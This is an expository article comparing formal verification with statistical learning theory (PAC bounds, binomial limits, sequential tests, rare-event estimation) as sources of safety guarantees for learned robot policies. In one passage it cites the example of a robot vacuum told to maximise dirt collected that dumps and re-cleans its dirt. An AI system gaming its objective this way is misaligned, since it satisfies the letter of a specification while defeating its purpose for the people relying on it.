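# Statistical learning theory and formal verification as sources of safety guarantees for learned robot policies

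## Two kinds of safety claim about a learned robot policy

A robot policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into its actions. Engineers once wrote nearly all such rules by hand, but for tasks like steering by laser rangefinder or grasping unfamiliar objects they now often train a neural network instead. The trained network is called a learned policy or learned controller. It can perform very well, but nobody can show that it is safe by reading its weights. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, add that such policies generalise poorly to conditions unlike those they were trained in, and that small adversarial changes to their inputs can cause errors.

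Researchers use both formal verification and statistical learning theory to give guarantees about learned robot policies, but the theorems differ in logical form. Formal verification is the mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. It comes from computer science, where engineers use it on circuits and on software that must not fail. Statistical learning theory bounds how a rule will perform on new cases, given how it performed on a sample.

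### A robot in a corridor

Consider a small wheeled robot that has to drive down a corridor without a collision. At each time step t the robot has a state x(t), which collects its position, heading and speed. The policy, written π, does not see this state. It receives a sensor reading y(t), such as the distances to the nearest surface in several directions, and returns an action u(t), here a steering command. The robot's physics then produce the next state:

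y(t) = g(x(t), E),  u(t) = π(y(t)),  x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), E)

E is the environment, meaning everything outside the policy that affects what happens, such as the width of the corridor, the boxes on the floor, the starting position or a patch of slippery tile. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses this setup and treats E as the only source of randomness, so π and E together determine everything that follows. The equations form a closed loop. A steering command moves the robot, the movement changes the next reading, and that reading determines the next command. A run repeats this loop for a fixed number of steps T.

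Because of the closed loop, we can't tell whether the robot is safe by analysing the network alone. A network might steer away from the nearer wall on every possible reading, and the robot could still scrape that wall because it turns too slowly. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) therefore analysed the network and vehicle together, on what amounts to a real version of the corridor robot. Their small racing car measures distance by laser (LiDAR), and a neural network steers it at constant throttle through hallways with right-angle turns. In the task they tried to verify, the car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, taking ten readings a second. It must never come within 0.3 m of either wall.

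That last requirement is a safety property, a condition that every state in the run must meet. Let c(x) be the distance from the robot to the nearest wall, minus 0.3 m. The run is safe if c(x(t)) ≥ 0 at all seventy steps, and the states with c(x) < 0 form the unsafe set, A. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) define safety in the same form for the same kind of car in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They also record the smallest value of c during a run, because a yes-or-no property counts a run as safe whether it clears the margin by a metre or a centimetre.

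### The two claims side by side

Someone who wants to verify the corridor robot chooses a set I of starting states and a set W of disturbances that the robot must tolerate, such as sideways pushes up to a certain strength. Someone who wants a statistical guarantee chooses a probability distribution D over environments and draws a sample S of n environments from it. They aim to prove the following claims, where ∀ means "for every" and Pr means "the probability that".

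> Formal verification: for every starting state in the set and every allowed disturbance, the model never enters the unsafe set.
>
> ∀ x(0) ∈ I, ∀ w(0), …, w(T−1) ∈ W, ∀ t ∈ {0, …, T}: x(t) ∉ A

> Statistical learning theory: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the failure rate over the distribution is at most ε.
>
> Pr over S [ F(π) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, where F(π) = Pr over E from D [ the run of π in E enters A ]

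*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states the first claim in terms of sets. The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop can occupy at that step, from any start in I and under any allowed disturbance. The claim is that this set contains none of the states that are unsafe at step t. Tools that prove such a claim compute with whole regions of states at once. The claim doesn't involve probability. It must hold under the worst allowed disturbances, and a single start from which the model reaches the unsafe set makes it false, however unlikely that start may be.

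In the second claim, the disturbances and the rest of the environment are random. A single collision does not refute the claim, because a failure rate of at most ε allows some collisions. To get such a bound, one counts the failures in sampled runs and adds a margin for the limited sample size. The "for every" in this claim ranges over distributions. The standard theorems hold for any distribution D, so nobody has to know D or write it down.

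Majumdar and colleagues, for example, trained obstacle-avoidance policies for a simulated wheeled robot with a depth sensor on 1,000 environments and guaranteed an expected collision-free rate of 87.9% in new ones, or ε = 0.121 in the notation above. Training produces a distribution over policies, and the guarantee averages over policies drawn at random from it as well as over environments. This kind of guarantee is called a PAC-Bayes bound. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that roboticists increasingly use such bounds to certify policies and also minimize them during training.

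### What ε, δ and i.i.d. refer to

The statistical claim contains two nested probabilities, which readers easily confuse. Cleaveland and colleagues point out both and explain that the outer one arises because the data are finite.

The inner probability is the failure rate in future runs, and ε is its upper limit. If ε is 0.05, the robot collides in at most about five of every hundred runs over a long series of new environments drawn from D.

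The outer probability concerns the sample, which may be unrepresentative. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a visitor to an island who judges its papayas by tasting a few. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that none of the ones the visitor tries are. In the corridor, the more worrying error is a sample that makes the policy look safer than it is. A policy that collides in one environment out of ten still has about a 12% chance of completing twenty independent runs without a collision (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The number δ limits the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the stated bound is false, and 1 − δ is the confidence. If a hundred laboratories each draw their own sample and compute a bound with δ = 0.01, on average at most one of them will get a false bound, and that laboratory cannot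 tell from its own data that the bound is false.

In general, neither δ nor ε can be zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that δ is needed because the sample is random, and ε because even a representative sample is finite and may miss fine details of D. This style of guarantee is therefore called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

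The theorems usually require the sample to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every environment is drawn from the same distribution D and no draw influences another. A thousand runs in a single corridor count as at most one draw from a distribution over corridors, so they provide little evidence about the next building. The seventy sensor readings within one run are not independent, because each depends on where earlier commands have taken the robot. For a claim about collisions per run, the sample size is therefore the number of runs, each in a newly drawn environment.

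Neither ε nor δ describes what will happen from a particular state. Suppose that D places the robot uniformly along the 20 cm starting range, with everything else the same each time, and that the policy always hits the wall from one strip two millimetres wide and never from anywhere else. The strip is 1% of the range, so the failure rate is 1% and a bound of ε = 0.01 is true. But the probability of a crash is one from any start on the strip and zero from any other start in the range. The 1% figure is an average over the starts that D produces. Lowering δ does not help, because δ concerns how the sample came out and would have the same value if the strip lay elsewhere or did not exist. Cleaveland and colleagues warn against looking only at a system's average performance when safety may depend on its worst cases.

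### What each claim takes as given

A verification result depends on a model of the system. Ivanov and colleagues described their car with a bicycle model, a standard simplification for vehicles that steer with the front wheels. They assumed no sideways slip, which they judged harmless at low speed, and modelled the LiDAR geometrically, with each ray returning the exact distance to the wall it meets. In real hallways, reflective surfaces send some rays astray. With all such surfaces covered, the real car drove safely roughly 90% of the time, and the remaining crashes came from LiDAR faults that the team could not fully eliminate. With the surfaces uncovered, the car crashed more often. These crashes are consistent with the proof, which did not cover a LiDAR that returns false distances.

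*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In the real hallway, φ was false. A guarantee can also fail because ψ, the specification, doesn't capture what we want. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies "do not enter the unsafe set". Akinwande and colleagues therefore also require the robot to reach a goal region from every start within the time allowed. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and so dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again. They add that one cannot verify the specification itself, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

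A statistical result also needs a specification, since someone has to define failure before counting failures, but it doesn't need a model. Majumdar and colleagues require only that the policy can be run in the sampled environments and the cost recorded, and they allow runs on the physical robot where a failure does no harm. If the runs take place in a simulator, as most of theirs did, the bound applies to simulated runs, and the simulator's accuracy becomes an assumption much like φ.

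The statistical bound applies only to new environments drawn from D, the distribution that produced the sample. If a company samples office corridors and then sends the robot to a hospital, the bound doesn't cover the hospital. Ordinary testing isn't based on a distribution, because engineers choose the scenarios themselves and look for failures. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies widely on such testing because it scales, but that it cannot provide formal guarantees. A clean record on hand-picked scenarios supports neither the statistical claim nor the claim about every state. The same number of clean runs in environments drawn independently from D would support the statistical claim, but would not prove the claim about every state.

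### A judgement from 2015

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark begin their discussion of verification in *AI Magazine* with a difference between robots and ordinary software. A programmer can prove a program correct relative to a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot operates in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. This is a reason to let the robot learn, but learning makes verification harder. Statistical learning theory does provide ε-δ bounds, they write, but "mostly for the somewhat unrealistic settings" of supervised learning from i.i.d. data and of single-agent reinforcement learning with simple architectures and full observability. Even in those settings, in their view, meaningful guarantees need "prohibitively large sample sizes".

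For the corridor robot this amounts to two objections. The first is that the assumptions do not fit the robot. In supervised learning a program predicts labels for independent examples, so a wrong answer on one does not change the next, but the robot acts in a closed loop, where a wrong turn alters every later reading. Full observability would mean that the policy sees the entire state, but the robot sees only distances. The second objection is that a bound that does apply may require more runs than anyone can collect. Russell and colleagues do not say at what ε and δ, or for what class of policies, the sample becomes prohibitive, so one has to test their judgement with numbers in each case.

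*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, repeats the sentence about ε-δ bounds but suggests that software engineering methods and standards, rather than formal verification, may be the best way to gain high confidence in large, complex AI systems. Alternatively, it says, formal verification may be better in the long run but too expensive for the teams that need it first.

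In the shorter article, Russell and colleagues considered work on verifying robotic systems highly relevant but thought that it also faced the difficulties of the statistical bounds. Eleven years later, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett still call scalability the central obstacle to proofs about neural networks in closed loop, because the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications.

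## What test runs prove about a finished policy

For a finished policy, a short calculation shows when the required sample becomes prohibitively large. A policy is finished if the engineers freeze it before they draw the test environments and then deploy it unchanged, regardless of how they trained it. If they use the test runs to choose among several candidates, the bounds below no longer hold as stated. The next section covers that case.

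### From a count of failures to a bound

The corridor robot makes N test runs, each in a new environment that the tester draws independently from D. Zᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Since the policy never changes, the results behave like N tosses of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability F, the failure rate. The tester sees k collisions, a proportion F̂ = k/N, and wants an upper limit on F that is wrong with probability at most δ.

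Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the observed proportion flatters the policy by t or more:

> Pr [ F − F̂ ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a times its own mean with probability at most 1/a. Applied to exp(sN(F − F̂)) for some s > 0, it bounds the left side by exp(−sNt) times the mean of that exponential. Because the runs are independent, this mean is a product of N factors, one per run. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), because each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4t makes the product smallest and gives exp(−2Nt²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for t, we get the bound:

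> With confidence 1 − δ:  F ≤ F̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

For 1,000 runs at 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.605/2,000) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The formula doesn't depend on the network, so a policy with a billion weights needs no more runs than one with a hundred.

The margin is the same however many runs failed, which is wasteful for a good policy. The variance of a single result is F(1 − F), which is largest at F = ½, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for that worst case. A policy that hardly ever fails produces much steadier counts. Clopper and Pearson's exact binomial bound, from 1934, takes advantage of this. For k < N, its upper limit ε is the solution of

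> Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. In words, ε is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have had probability δ. Any higher rate would make the result less likely still. Here are both upper limits for 1,000 runs at 99% confidence:

| Collisions in 1,000 runs | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
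|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 54.8% | 53.7% |

The two nearly agree for a policy that fails half the time and differ by a factor of ten for one that never failed in testing. With no failures, only the i = 0 term remains and the equation has a simple solution:

> (1 − ε)ᴺ = δ, so ε = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ) / N

Under the zero-failure rule, if a policy completes n independent test runs without failing, its failure rate is below about 3.0/n at 95% confidence, or 4.6/n at 99%. Statisticians often call the 95% version the rule of three. To support a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 failure-free runs at 95% confidence or about 460 at 99%, which takes a few days with a small robot.

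A robot may well make another 1,000 runs soon after the test. If F is exactly at the limit of 0.46%, we should expect 4.6 collisions in those runs, and about one time in fifty there will be ten or more. The probability of at least one collision is 99%. We set the limit at the rate where 1,000 clean runs have a probability of 1%, and that probability is the same for the next 1,000 runs as for the first. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A policy that collides on average once in a thousand runs would pass a 1,000-run test without a collision 37% of the time.

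### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking, a simulation-based relative of formal verification, uses the same bounds. The user supplies an executable probabilistic model and a property written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events in a run. For the corridor robot the property could be □≤₇₀ (c ≥ 0), which means that the clearance c is non-negative at every step up to the seventieth. Adding a destination gives (c ≥ 0) U≤₇₀ goal, which means that the robot reaches the goal within seventy steps and keeps c non-negative until then. The tool generates random runs of the model, checks the formula on each one and records a 1 if it holds or a 0 if it doesn't. It then computes an interval for the probability that the formula holds.

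Ordinary probabilistic model checking explores every state of the model and computes that probability exactly, so it needs more time and memory as the number of states grows. Statistical model checking keeps only the current run in memory. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that it easily beats exhaustive tools in competitions that accept statistical answers. The method is simplest for properties with a time limit. Without a limit, the tool has to recognise when a run can no longer reach the states of interest, which in general may require storing a large part of the state space.

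The user must also decide when to stop sampling, and one option is to fix the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The Hoeffding-type bound that this literature credits to Masashi Okamoto requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson interval requires at most 9,701, when the true probability is near one half. They therefore advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities, although most of the tools with a sound method still used it.

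With a sequential rule, the user checks the results as they arrive, which helps when the only question is whether the failure rate is above or below some threshold. The classic method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the user accepts either answer for rates between 0.5% and 1.5%. After each run, the computer updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a 1.5% failure rate to their probability at 0.5%. A successful run multiplies this ratio by 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99, and a failure multiplies it by 3. If the user stops as soon as the ratio falls to 0.01 or rises to 100, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1% in either direction. A policy that never fails passes after 456 runs, and each failure adds about 109 more. The test usually rejects a bad policy much sooner.

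Other stopping rules that look just as reasonable break the guarantee. One recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough, but the width depends on the results. The textbook interval has a half-width proportional to √(F̂(1 − F̂)/N), which is zero as long as no run has failed, so a few lucky runs at the start can end the test. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools and found that only two of the ten that offer sequential estimation of probabilities used a provably sound method, compared with five of the eight that accept a fixed number of runs. Their own tool, MODES, now computes the number of runs beforehand from the Clopper–Pearson worst case.

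Another remedy is to use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, so the user can stop testing at any time for any reason. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to models in which an agent chooses actions and chance determines the results.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) goes beyond a single probability to quantiles and the average over the worst outcomes, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The inequality guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that, after N runs, the observed share of runs below a value differs from the true share by at most √(ln(2/δ)/2N), for all values at once. One could apply it to the smallest clearances that Cleaveland and colleagues recorded for their car. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, it would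 give the share of runs that come closer to the wall than any chosen distance to within 5.1 percentage points, for all distances together. Hoeffding's one-sided margin for one distance chosen beforehand is 4.8 points, so covering all distances in both directions widens the margin only slightly. The margin is still too wide to reveal much about very rare close passes.

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues extended statistical model checking to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). They start from a Markov decision process, a formal model that leaves the choice of action open in each state and gives the probabilities of the next state for each action. The trained network supplies the action, so only chance remains and a tool can sample runs as usual. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) describes their test problem, a driving task in which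 a vehicle must reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a boundary wall. The network can have any architecture because the method uses only its outputs. As *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out, however, someone has to write a formal, executable model of the whole decision problem, and the bound applies only to that model.

*Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) illustrates why one samples whole runs instead of scoring the network's individual decisions. In Frozen Lake, a standard toy problem, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. A network could copy an expert in every state except one, where its action leads into a hole. It would match the expert's decisions almost perfectly, but if the route usually passes through that state, most runs would end in the hole.

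### Trials on real robots

A simulator can produce 10,000 runs overnight. On hardware, a person usually has to put the objects back after every attempt, and robotics papers typically report 10 to 60 trials per policy. The exact bounds are still valid with so few trials, but they are wide.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. During training, the table held no other objects. When they added objects that included another red one, the arm succeeded in 4 of 50 trials. When the added objects were all other colours, it succeeded in 38 of 50. At 95% confidence, the lower limits on the success rate are 3.5% and 64.1% respectively. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore deploy the policy in the second setting, but the trials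 don't support a requirement of 70%, even though the arm succeeded in 76% of them.

Vincent and colleagues' bound is slightly tighter than Clopper and Pearson's. Success counts are whole numbers, so the Clopper-Pearson bound usually holds with a little more confidence than the user requested. Vincent and colleagues remove this excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before computing the limit. Because the number is random, two laboratories with identical results can report slightly different limits. The team also checked the guarantee in five simulated tasks, computing 100 limits per task from 40 runs each. Depending on the task, between 90% and 97% of the limits held, compared with the intended 95%. The raw success rate overestimated the true rate about half the time.

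The guarantee assumes that the testers decide on the number of runs and how to choose starting conditions before they begin. Vincent and colleagues give two examples of how this assumption can fail. A team might keep testing until it has enough successes, so that the results influence the sample size, or the light might change at sunset halfway through the trials, so that the runs no longer come from one distribution.

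Robot trials come in one at a time, and evaluators naturally want to stop when the answer seems obvious or add twenty more when it doesn't. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) designed STEP, a test that allows both when comparing two policies. They first showed the problem by repeating a standard fixed-sample test as trials accumulated. For equally good policies, it gave false positives more often than the nominal 5%, since each additional look at the data is another chance for one to occur.

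To use STEP, the tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall error probability, such as 5%. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping after one trial per policy, after two, and so on. It divides the 5% evenly among the possible stopping points. At each point, it marks as many pairs as it can while keeping the chance of having wrongly declared a winner within the total allotted so far, whatever success rate the two policies share. During the trials, the tester looks up the current counts and stops if that pair is marked. If the tester reaches the maximum without a marked pair, the test ends without a verdict.

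| Comparison | Observed success rates | Trials per policy until STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Mopping up a spill, unfamiliar against familiar objects (hardware) | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Folding a towel, early against late in training (hardware) | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two published models (hardware) | 68% and 76% | no decision after 100 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56% | 131 |
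| Stacking a cube (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The ranges come from different maximums, between 50 and 500 trials, and the simulated comparisons used a stricter error limit of 1%. The carrot result is the most troubling for common practice, because a paper might easily report a lead of eight points over 100 trials per policy as an improvement. Snyder and colleagues calculated that if the true rates equalled the observed ones, a confident decision would require a budget of about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times the norm.

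*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces N-SCORE, a newer test that also accepts partial credit. The test keeps an account, like a gambler's, that starts at 1. In each trial the old policy receives a score r₀ and the new one a score r₁, both between 0 and 1, and the test multiplies the account by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀). The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the account doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how long the test continues. With α = 0.05, the tester declares the new policy better once the account reaches 20. At a constant stake of one half, eight trials in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since they bring the account to 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

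On five long manipulation tasks in simulation, the fixed plan required 2,000 runs. STEP needed 1,280 when runs were scored only as success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 598 with credit for completed subtasks. On hardware, the fixed plan required 500 runs, STEP 376, and N-SCORE 286. When runs were scored only as success or failure, STEP was still more efficient than N-SCORE. Partial credit requires some care when assessing safety, because a policy can complete more subtasks on average and still knock things over more often.

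Seven policies make 21 pairs, and because each comparison is another chance for error, a cautious tester would divide the error probability among all of them. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a division, but whenever a pair is settled, it passes that pair's share on to the pairs that are still open. It also runs the next trial where it is most likely to settle a comparison. In the paper's data, which cover more than 7,000 runs of more than 20 policies, this saved up to half of the hardware trials that other rigorous methods needed. On RoboArena, a benchmark of real-world trials contributed by laboratories in different places, 5,106 runs of seven policies were enough to place two of them last and second to last at 90% confidence, while the other five remained tied. The benchmark's leaderboard ranked all seven in order, using a method without such a guarantee.

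These tests show which policy is better, but not whether the better one is safe. A handful of trials can be enough to show that a policy with a 20% failure rate is better than one with a 50% failure rate, though it still fails one time in five. A claim about the failure rate itself needs the binomial limit, which published evaluations often lack. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot policies encode their actions, evaluates them on between 50 and 500 simulated episodes per task or group of tasks. It computes intervals by the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the success rate varies. This usually works well for middling success rates. But if all 50 episodes succeed, every new sample is perfect too and the interval has zero width, whereas the exact limit at 95% confidence would still allow a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

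Simulation can replace some hardware trials if one measures its error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tests the policy in n real environments, reproduces each of them in a simulator, and simulates many more. The estimate of real performance is the average simulated score plus a correction, which is the average difference between real and simulated scores in the n pairs. The resulting interval covers real performance even if the simulator is biased, and in the paper's experiments the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20–25%. The reduction is limited because the correction can be estimated only from environments tested on hardware. Even if simulation and reality agree in all n pairs, by the zero-failure rule they could still disagree in up to about 3/n of cases at 95% confidence, and those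 cases could include a rare accident that the simulator does not reproduce.

### Very small failure rates

The corridor robot's runs last seven seconds each, so a limit of 0.46% per run is compatible with about 2.4 collisions per hour of driving. The 1,000 runs behind that limit add up to less than two hours. Aircraft safety engineers usually aim for no more than one failure that could destroy the aircraft per billion flight hours.

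If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, a system survives T hours without one with probability exp(−λT). Setting this equal to δ gives the zero-failure rule for continuous operation:

> T = ln(1/δ) / λ

For λ = 10⁻⁹ and 95% confidence, T is about three billion failure-free hours. One robot running continuously would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 robots would need 34. A single failure would lengthen the test, and a software change would restart it because the bound applies only to the version tested.

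Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two alternatives to the long test. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, but they showed that these models also need impractical amounts of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Two versions that each failed independently once in 10,000 hours would rarely fail together, but different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they do would again require the long test.

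Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing roughly 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take about 8.8 billion miles.

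Reasoning about degrees of belief instead of confidence limits leads to much the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an assessor should believe after watching a system run for T hours without a failure. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a further s failure-free hours is T/(T + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. An assessor who wants to be confident about a billion hours must have watched for a comparable time or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

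A policy may still have a low failure rate, but for these reasons, counting failures in ordinary operation can't demonstrate it. Several methods avoid relying on such counts.

Rare-event simulation by splitting can estimate very small accident probabilities with far fewer runs than plain simulation. The analyst divides the path to an accident into stages, such as coming within 30 cm of the wall, then 20, then 10, then touching it. Whenever a simulated run reaches a stage, the computer saves its state and starts many new runs from there. The accident probability is the product of the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. In an idealised case with nine stages of probability 0.1 each, 1,000 runs per stage estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of about 28%. Plain simulation would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision. The method depends on accidents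 developing gradually through the chosen stages, which a crash that begins with a sensor fault in the middle of the corridor doesn't do. The simulator must also have the right probabilities for extremely rare combinations of events, and there are few real data to check them against.

Importance sampling instead makes dangerous environments more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. The analyst draws environments from a different distribution Q and weights each failure by D(E)/Q(E), the environment's probability in reality divided by its probability in the test. Suppose one corridor in 10,000 has a slippery tile, and the tester puts one in half of the runs. Each crash on a tile then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. If 30% of the runs with a tile end in a crash, tiles add 0.003 percentage points to the failure rate, and a few hundred runs are enough to estimate this.

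The tester must know D to compute the weights, but not to use the Hoeffding and binomial bounds. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling in simulation to obtain statistical confidence in the safety of a self-driving policy, but that the guarantees can be biased because the real distribution of environments is hard to model. Q must also cover every way of failing. If the tester thinks of slippery tiles but not of glass doors, collisions with glass doors will be rare in the test and will carry large weights when they occur. Budde and colleagues give an example in which a rare, large value dominates an average. A standard 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true value only about 39% of the time, because most sets of 500 runs missed the rare outcome.

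The remaining option is to use prior evidence, such as experience with earlier versions of the system or an analysis of its design. Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows this, but the prior evidence must then provide nearly all the support for a very low failure rate. Suppose a robot has run for 10,000 hours without a failure. If the failure rate were 10⁻³ per hour, the probability of such a run would be about 0.00005, so the test practically rules that rate out. At 10⁻⁶ the probability is 0.99, and at 10⁻⁹ it is 0.99999. The test therefore hardly helps to distinguish the last two rates, and anyone who claims the lower one must justify the factor of a thousand between them from prior evidence. This is difficult for a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations where the previous version had a good record.

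## Bounds for a policy trained on the same data

Suppose the engineers of the corridor robot have only 1,000 environments, use all of them for training, and get a policy that completes every one without a collision. The zero-failure rule would put the policy's failure rate below 0.46% at 99% confidence, but the rule applies only if the engineers fixed the policy before they drew the sample. Training selects a policy that does well in these particular environments, and that policy may do well there by luck.

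A policy that fails once in a hundred runs has a probability of about 0.00004 of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. We can ignore that possibility for one policy chosen in advance. But among a million such policies, about 43 on average would complete all 1,000 runs without a failure, and an algorithm that searches for policies with no failures would return one of them, even though its true failure rate is more than twice the stated limit.

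### A finite set of policies

The simplest repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If there are M candidate policies and we allow each one's limit to be wrong with probability δ/M, the probability that any of the limits is wrong is at most δ. We therefore replace δ by δ/M in the formulas for a fixed policy:

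> With confidence 1 − δ, for all M policies at once:  F(π) ≤ F̂(π) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

> If π had no failures in N runs:  F(π) ≤ 1 − (δ/M)^(1/N) ≈ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / N

With a million candidates and no failure in 1,000 runs, the limit rises from 0.46% to about 1.8%. Hoeffding's margin doubles from 4.8 to 9.6 percentage points. These limits hold for all candidates at once, so they apply to the chosen one however the algorithm selected it. The engineers only have to fix the list of candidates before they see the environments.

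The limit grows with the logarithm of M, so a thousand times as many candidates would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the 1.8%. But neural networks provide far more candidates than that. A computer typically stores a weight in 32 bits, which allows 2³² values, so each weight adds 22.2 to ln M. With ten weights, the limit after 1,000 clean runs is 20%. With 14,000 weights, which is small for a modern network, a limit of 1% would require about 31 million clean runs.

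### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The union bound charges for every policy separately, even if thousands of them behave identically in every corridor. Two classical measures of complexity count behaviours instead. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the largest number of environments for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of successes and failures. In one standard form of the bound, due to Vapnik, the margin is

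> √( ( d (ln(2N/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / N )

For 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, this is about 26 percentage points at d = 10 and 64 at d = 100.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the policy class can fit random noise on the sampled environments. A fair coin toss assigns heads or tails to each of the N environments. A policy's score is the number of its failures on heads minus the number on tails, divided by N. The complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over many rounds of tosses. The margin is twice the complexity plus a Hoeffding term. If the class can produce every pattern of failures, some policy fails on exactly the heads, which are about half the environments. The complexity is then ½ and the margin exceeds 100 percentage points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because every policy has a failure rate of at most 100%.

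The control theorist Mathukumalli Vidyasagar brought these tools into controller design in the 1990s. An engineer who is unsure of a machine's parameters can draw many random versions of the machine and choose the controller that works best on them. The VC dimension gives a number of versions that is enough. The method is feasible for a controller with a few adjustable numbers, although it calls for many versions.

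*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) points out that VC and Rademacher bounds are often vacuous for large neural networks. Such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels on ordinary training sets. The bounds must hold for every network in the class, including those that memorise the sample, even if training would never produce them.

### Treating a run as a prediction

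These bounds come from supervised learning, which has no closed loop. Majumdar and colleagues get around this difficulty by matching the parts of the two problems as follows:

| Supervised learning | Robot policy |
|---|---|
| Data point, such as an image | Environment E |
| Prediction for that data point | Whole run of the policy in E |
| Loss of the prediction | Cost of the run, between 0 and 1 |

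Once π is fixed, each environment produces one run with one cost. The costs are independent because the environments are. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, since the theorem uses only the final cost. This largely answers the 2015 objection that ε-δ bounds suit only supervised learning from i.i.d. data. Any supervised learning bound that needs only independent data and a bounded loss also applies to policies in this way.

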